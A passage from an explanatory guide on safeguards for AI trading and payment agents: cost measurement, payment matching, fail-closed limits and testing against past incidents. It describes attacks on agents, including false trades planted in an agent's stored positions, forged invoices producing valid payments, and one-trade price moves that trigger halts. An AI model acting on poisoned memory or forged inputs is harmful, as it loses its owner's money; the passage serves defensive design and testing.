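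After n trading days, the ratio of the steady loss to the standard deviation is √n / 4, so the loss takes 64 days to reach two standard deviations, and by then it totals $3,200. An owner can find the problem much sooner by measuring trading costs separately. For each order, the code records the midpoint between the bid and the ask when it sends the order, compares this with the price received, and adds the fees. A daily total of $50 is then visible almost immediately, because later changes in the share price don't affect it.

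Some losses come from bad choices rather than trading costs. An options agent can correctly predict that a share will rise and still lose money. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* calculates the result for a 30-day call bought before a scheduled announcement, when options are expensive because traders expect large price moves. If expected annual volatility then falls from 80% to 25%, the call loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%. The agent can lose at most the premium, so a worst-loss cap allows the trade, and the agent can repeat the mistake before every announcement.

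Another trader may also learn to profit from a predictable agent. In a thinly traded option, the agent's orders may be the only visible ones, so someone who recognises the pattern can take the other side at a price that favours them. The study recommends refusing options with too little trading and varying the time and size of orders. Nobody has measured how much these steps protect an honest agent or how much they cost in worse trades.

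Yan and colleagues also recorded losses that would be hard for any cap to catch. They added false trades to the file where an agent stored its positions. For the agent that chose its own tools, the return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, a difference of about $297 on $5,000. But the account still made money, its average position shrank, and its largest fall from a peak was only 3.41%, so only a very tight loss limit would have stopped the agent.

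The effects on the fixed-step agent were much smaller. Reversing the directions in its prompt reduced its return from 0.91% to 0.57%, but its positions stayed about the same size. The drop in return may be chance, since the unaltered agent returned 0.91% in one comparison and 0.99% in another.

A monthly review can catch some of what the caps miss. The owner can compare the agent's return with that of an index fund, or with what the same account would have returned without any trades, and check whether the recorded reasons for a sample of trades were true. One month's return is weak evidence of skill, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding large gaps. Checking the reasons can reveal that the agent relied on a false memory or a fake news item, even when the trade made money.

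### Paying the wrong approved recipient

Suppose an owner has approved two plumbers and set a $200 cap, and the agent sends $180 to the plumber who didn't do the work. The payment goes through because the recipient is approved and the amount is under the cap. An agent can also pay the right plumber twice, perhaps because the first confirmation was slow to arrive.

Code can prevent many of these errors by requiring each payment to match an unpaid bill. The owner or an accounting program creates a record with the recipient's account number, the amount and an invoice number. The payment code checks that the payment matches all three, pays the bill once, and marks it as paid. If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the code looks up the first payment before trying again.

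This moves the problem to the record of bills. If the agent can create bills from emails, a forged invoice can produce a matching record and a valid payment, so a person or a trusted accounting system has to approve new bills. The owner can also set a monthly cap for each recipient, such as $300 for the plumber, so repeated mistakes can't use up the whole budget. Paying by a method that allows refunds reduces the loss further, but transfers from a crypto wallet don't have this protection.

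### When the limit causes the harm

A limit that blocks a good trade costs the owner whatever the trade would have earned. This cost is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the account. The owner can estimate it by recording blocked orders and later calculating what each would have gained or lost. If the code blocks many sound orders for the same reason, the owner may need a higher cap or a more precise rule. A few blocked orders that would have made money aren't enough to justify changing the limit, since an order can make money by luck even if it puts too much of the account at risk.

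Limits can also block one of two orders that are meant to work together. Suppose an agent wants to buy $2,400 of company C and sell short $2,400 of a similar company, so that a general fall in prices has little effect on the account. The first order passes. The second would take the account over its leverage cap, so the code refuses it. The account now has an unhedged bet on C, which the agent never intended.

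When an agent places two orders that depend on each other, a limit can block one and let the other through. To prevent this, the code can require the agent to submit both orders as a group and accept or refuse them together. This check can't guarantee that the market will fill both, so the code also needs a rule for closing the resulting position or alerting the owner if only one fills.

Refusing a whole group of orders can be worse than allowing some of them. If an account holds $10,000 of shares and the agent wants to reduce the risk with five short positions in similar companies, four of those positions may be better than none. Refusing the whole group makes sense when the orders create a new position that depends on all its parts. If each order reduces an existing risk, the code can check them one at a time.

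Citigroup's basket was meant as a hedge of this second kind. The fixed limits removed 58 orders and let the other 291 continue. Since the basket was a mistake, removing any order reduced the damage. In a genuine hedge, the same limits would have removed some of the largest positions, so the remaining orders might have matched the risk poorly. The limit Citigroup added on the basket's total cancels all the orders together.

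An attacker may also try to trigger a halt, perhaps to keep the agent from buying or from maintaining a hedge. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 units of a rarely traded token valued at $10 each and is set to halt if it loses $500. If somebody makes one small trade at $9.40, code that uses the last price calculates a $600 loss and halts the agent.

The owner can make such a halt harder to trigger by valuing the holdings at an average price or requiring confirmation from a second source. Either change delays the halt in a real crash, so the best setting depends on how easily one trade can move the price. The code should also send the owner the price that triggered the halt.

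### What to do when data is missing

When a check can't get the data it needs, it can refuse the order (*fail closed*) or let it through (*fail open*). Citigroup's systems did both on the same morning. A warning about the basket's total value couldn't calculate it because market data was missing, and the trader was able to continue. The trading system later rejected seven orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data or closed markets.

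The trader's own check also failed because data was missing. One field on the screen should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without a price, the system used −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected a sale of 58 million and took this figure as confirmation, although other fields showed the correct total.

A hard limit could fail in the same way. If the code used −1 as the price and compared the result with a cap of $100 million, it would find that

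−58,000,000 ≤ 100,000,000

and accept the order. The code should therefore test that a price exists, is positive and is recent before it does any other calculation. It should never store a missing price as an ordinary number such as −1 or 0.

Knight's price limit had a related gap. It kept the price of customers' orders within 9.5% of the best quote, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. If a limit can't apply to some kind of order, the code must apply another limit to those orders or refuse them.

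If limits fail closed, a lost price feed can prevent an agent from selling during a crash. The owner can decide in advance which actions remain available without current data. Cancelling an order is usually safe. The code could also let the agent sell shares that the broker's latest records show it holds, up to a fixed number per hour and at or above a minimum price the owner set earlier. New purchases can wait until the feed returns.

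The same rule applies if the program that runs the check crashes. The agent should then be unable to trade, which requires that it have no other way to reach the broker. The owner also needs a separate way to close positions, such as the broker's own app.

### Testing with random orders and past incidents

A test with a few ordinary orders would have found the gap in Webull's interface if one of them had been an oversized options order. Other faults appear only in rare sequences of events. To find these, a developer can generate sequences at random:

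1. Create a random series of new orders, changes, cancellations, partial fills and lost replies.
2. Run the series through the real checking code, connected to a simulated exchange.
3. After every step, calculate the account's exposure from the simulated exchange's records and confirm that it is within the cap.

The calculation in step 3 must not use the checking code's own total, because a bug in that total would then hide itself. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 series, a test of N independent series finds it with probability

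1 − 0.9999^N

This is about 95% for 30,000 series. Random amounts rarely fall near a cap, so the developer should add values just below, exactly at and just above it, along with zero, negative numbers and missing prices. The test should also include orders that the code should accept, because otherwise code that refuses everything would pass.

Random tests can't show that the owner chose the right rule. Replaying past incidents helps, because each one is a loss that somebody's rules failed to prevent.

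| Incident | What to replay | What the code should do |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A program keeps resending part of an order | Stop when the parts add up to the full order |
| Webull's interface | An oversized order of each type the broker accepts | Refuse all of them |
| Citigroup | A dollar amount in the quantity field while the price feed is down | Refuse the whole basket |
| *TradeTrap* | A report of holdings that never changes | Halt when it disagrees with the trade log |
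| Lobstar Wilde | A transfer of tokens that the agent undervalues | Look up the value and refuse the transfer |

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends replaying attacks through the agent's real order path on a paper-trading account before the agent goes live, and publishing the worst loss from each resulting order. Of the 26 systems in the study, none has a documented full test against attacks, and only four have a documented partial test.

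The developer should also vary each incident, since an exact copy tests only one version of the mistake. Knight had a warning ten months before its large loss. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks was still using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its procedures, but according to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

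That earlier loss also shows that testing can be dangerous. Test programs should have no access to the keys of a live account, and the live agent should refuse prices marked as test data. After each update, the developer can send an order slightly over the cap through every server and confirm that each refuses it. The order should be small enough that the owner could afford it if it were filled, which may require lowering the cap for the test.
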